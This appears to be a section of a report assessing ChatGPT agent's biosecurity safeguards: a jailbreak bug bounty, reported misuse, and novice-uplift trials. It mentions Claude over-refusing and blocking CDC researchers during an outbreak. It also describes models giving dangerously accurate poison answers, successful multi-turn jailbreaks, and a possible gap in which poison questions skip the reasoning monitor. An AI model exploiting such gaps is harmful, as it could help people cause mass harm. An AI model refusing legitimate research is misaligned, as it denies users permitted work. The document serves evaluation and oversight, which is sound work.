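On the day of the launch, OpenAI offered money to anyone who could defeat the released product's safeguards. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a prize of $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the agent answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a new chat, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

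Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after customers received the agent. OpenAI chose the participants from invited experts and applicants, and all had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the agent's answers and their findings.

The bounty could have shown how hard the released agent was to jailbreak, since it had a fixed target and a clear definition of success. But OpenAI has not published the results and the agreement prevents participants from announcing them, so there is no public record of whether anyone won, how many people tried or how far they got.

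OpenAI's later announcements don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September and also required that the winning prompt not set off moderation. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* mentions the campaign on ChatGPT agent without giving results. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the top prize to $50,000. The higher prize might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted more skilled people to look for them.

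OpenAI has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but that reason does not apply to saying whether anyone won, at least once it has fixed whatever they found.

### Reports of real misuse

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The details here come from three summaries of the article, none of which mentions ChatGPT agent.

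*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) dates the requests to the summer of 2025. The article strongly implies they came from real users rather than testers, and OpenAI told the Journal that most concerned poisons. Experts on biology and terrorism who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers dangerously accurate. Some instructions were at a high school student's level. OpenAI banned the users but did not inform the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

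The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* connects the affair to GPT-5, released in August 2025, though the timing also fits the agent, released in July. The article also relays that OpenAI's staff kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that the company still lowered its risk rating in the autumn.

The report is still relevant to the agent because it describes how similar defences worked on real users. The bans suggest that OpenAI could detect people who asked for such help, but in at least some cases it acted only after the model had given them accurate answers. OpenAI's argument for the agent allowed for this, since it relied on catching misuse before severe harm, not before the first harmful answer. The summaries omit how long the users had been active before OpenAI banned them, which is needed to test that argument.

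The design of the agent's safeguards may also have been weak against poisons. OpenAI said the first monitor looked for content about biology, and the high-risk dual-use category covered only things that reproduce themselves, so a question about an ordinary chemical poison might never have reached the reasoning monitor. If GPT-5's safeguards had the same scope, that could help explain why so many of the reported requests concerned poisons, but this is conjecture.

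However, the Journal also reported, according to The Decoder, that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, so as not to obstruct health researchers. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* describes such a case, in which restrictions on Anthropic's Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

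The same article summarises tests by Cisco, which tried to obtain information about biological weapons from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Cisco's researchers got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

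The Next Web does not give a score for ChatGPT agent or say that Cisco tested it, so that range does not include a result for the agent. It also does not say whether the developers' monitors and account bans were in place during Cisco's attacks, or only the models' refusals. In OpenAI's own tests, refusals alone failed on 12.1% of the specialists' prompts.

UK AISI was still breaking OpenAI's safeguards in 2026. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the then-newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

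## Did the agent help people with no biology training?

In OpenAI's experiment, people without biology training scored about as well on two written quizzes about biological threats with ChatGPT agent as without it. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect. The published figures support that conclusion, though only narrowly for one quiz, and they don't rule out a moderate benefit.

This was the card's most direct test of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI compared with other resources. The biology experts had only estimated whom the agent might help.

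### Two quizzes, an hour each

OpenAI ran the experiment in two waves. Experienced red teamers without biosafety backgrounds tried out the method first. A vendor then supplied contractors with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to the agent.

Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one on abrin, a plant poison, and the other apparently on anthrax, a bacterial disease. They had the agent for one quiz, and for the other they could use search engines and other resources but no language model. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit for how specific and complete each answer was.

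| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference, with 95% interval | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3.2 to +14.8) | 0.26 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13.1 to +11.3) | −0.03 |

OpenAI published the averages, their 95% intervals and the group sizes. The last two columns are calculated from them.

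The group sizes suggest that 48 people took the anthrax quiz without the agent and the abrin quiz with it, while the others did the reverse. This design is sensible because a more able group would make the agent look better on one quiz and worse on the other. But OpenAI did not say whether it assigned people at random, whether the graders knew who had used the agent, or whether the scores include the first wave. Its description also implies that the quiz with the agent always came second, in which case practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

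### What p = 0.95 means here

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than a Cohen's d of 0.6, a benchmark the company had chosen in advance. It reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. This was not a test of whether the agent had any effect, so the high p-values do not mean it almost certainly had none.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. At a d of 0.6, the average person with the agent would outscore about 73% of the people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. OpenAI called this a large effect, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

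The standard deviations can be calculated from the published intervals. For the 38 people who took the abrin quiz without the agent, the margin of 4.3 points is about 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is 2.2 points and the standard deviation is 13.5 (the standard error times the square root of 38). The same calculation gives 27.9 for the 48 people with the agent, and the pooled standard deviation is 22.7. Dividing the observed gain of 5.8 points by 22.7 gives a d of 0.26. The benchmark d of 0.6 corresponds to a gain of 13.6 points on this quiz and about 16 points on the anthrax quiz.

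A p-value of 0.95 means that if the agent's true effect on the abrin quiz had been exactly 0.6, about 95% of such experiments would have shown a bigger benefit than this one did. That is moderate evidence against a large effect. For anthrax the figure is about 99%, which is stronger evidence.

The design made it very hard for the agent to "fail" OpenAI's test. If the true effect had been 0.6, the result would have been non-significant 95% of the time. On the abrin quiz, the true effect would have had to be about 1.15, or 26 points, to give an 80% chance of a significant result. A non-significant result on its own is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect, and the intervals are a better guide.

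### Which effects the figures rule out

The interval for the abrin quiz runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. It includes zero and barely includes the 13.6-point gain that OpenAI treated as large, but it excludes a gain of 20 points. If the agent made no difference, a gap of 5.8 points or more in either direction would occur about one time in five.

The anthrax quiz results rule out a gain of 16 points but not one of 10. Averaging the two differences gives a gain of about 2.5 points, with an interval from roughly −5 to +10 if the two results are independent. The agent's average benefit was probably small but could have been moderate. OpenAI would have needed about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26 standard deviations.

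Average scores also don't show whether the agent helped some people a great deal and held others back, for instance by refusing. This may have happened on the abrin quiz, where scores were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. On the anthrax quiz the spread was almost the same, so the abrin result may be chance. Still, a few very high scores would matter more for safety than a small change in the average, and OpenAI did not publish individual results.

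It is also hard to know what the scores mean in practice, because OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison and did not say what score would worry it.

### A test of the product, not the model

The participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, so the model could refuse their questions. A small effect could mean either that the model could not help novices much or that its safeguards blocked much of the help it could have given. OpenAI did not report how often the agent refused or whether anyone got past a refusal.

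The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the High classification, which depends on how much the model could help a novice without safeguards. OpenAI listed the experiment among its tests of safeguards and claimed only that it gave "some additional reassurance". A third group using the helpful-only version would have separated the two explanations. If that group had scored 30 points higher, for example, OpenAI would have had evidence both that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards worked.

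The contractors were also less prepared than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High capability, who have some relevant training. The seven outside experts had expected the agent to be most helpful to people with some laboratory experience.

### Short sessions and gradual leakage

Participants had an hour to answer 10 to 15 questions, or four to six minutes for each. ChatGPT agent usually took 5 to 30 minutes on a task. Someone who gave it one question at a time could easily have run out of time, so the quiz may not have shown the agent's main strength, which is searching at length through scattered publications.

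Written answers are an imperfect substitute for laboratory work, and they could overstate or understate how much the agent helps. A person can copy a correct answer without being able to carry it out. But a quiz also doesn't measure the help a model might offer after an experiment fails, when the user can describe what went wrong and try again.

The time limit matters most for OpenAI's claim that the novice experiment "demonstrated" a low risk of gradual leakage, in which a user obtains dangerous information a little at a time over many sessions.

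The experiment offers some support. If the agent had given away dangerous details freely, an hour would probably have been enough to show it. The experiment is weaker evidence about gradual leakage, because each participant had one quiz with the agent and OpenAI did not report asking anyone to spread their questions over several sessions. A one-hour quiz can't show whether a gain too small to detect in that time would add up over the weeks or months of a real attack or stop growing after the first day.

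A suitable test would give people several weeks, tell them to break up their requests, and measure how much of the forbidden material they could assemble. It would also leave account bans in place, since OpenAI was relying on bans to stop persistent users.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

While OpenAI prepared the launch, the research non-profit Active Site was starting a much longer trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that stood in for building a virus, using a type that cannot reproduce on its own. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which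 group had produced them.

The models tested included o3 and, from August, GPT-5, but the published list did not include ChatGPT agent. The developers' safety classifiers were turned off, so the trial came closer than OpenAI's quizzes to measuring how much the models themselves could help.

Only 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The researchers had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

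The AI group did better at some individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. As in OpenAI's experiment, a very large effect looks unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

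That last finding suggests that the novices lacked skills that text cannot easily teach. But bad advice was also part of the problem, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group were counted as having requested the right pieces. Many had requested wrong ones too, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

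Twelve people finished the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly, so the hands-on work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. The 41% could be too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so repeating the trial with newer models might show a larger benefit.

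### More time, more models

Longer sessions at a computer produced a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several models, including o3, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They reported that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

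On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts using the internet 22.2%. AI gave no benefit on a long virology task in which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because participants didn't have to search for the paper. If so, much of AI's contribution was finding the right literature, which was also ChatGPT agent's clearest strength.

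In the later study, about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. OpenAI's participants may have had more trouble, which could help explain the smaller effect in its experiment. The extra time, the choice of models and the different questions could also explain it. The later study also has weaknesses. Ten people did most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and they knew which condition they were in.

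The largest of these trials found no substantial benefit in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a pre-release model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college-level course, which made them closer to OpenAI's definition of a novice than OpenAI's own contractors were. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

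Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand to count a benefit only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. On OpenAI's quizzes, 10% of the scale would be 10 points, a lower and therefore stricter limit than OpenAI's benchmark of about 14 to 16. Neither quiz alone rules out a 10-point gain.

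Nobody carried out these plans, so the study has the same main limitation as a written quiz. It improves on OpenAI's experiment in its size, blind grading and clear rule for what counts as a meaningful benefit.

OpenAI could hardly have fitted a laboratory trial into its launch schedule. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial wrote for METR (2026) that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposed running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This would mean accepting some extra risk between trials, which is easier to justify for a product like ChatGPT agent because OpenAI can tighten its safeguards after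 release.
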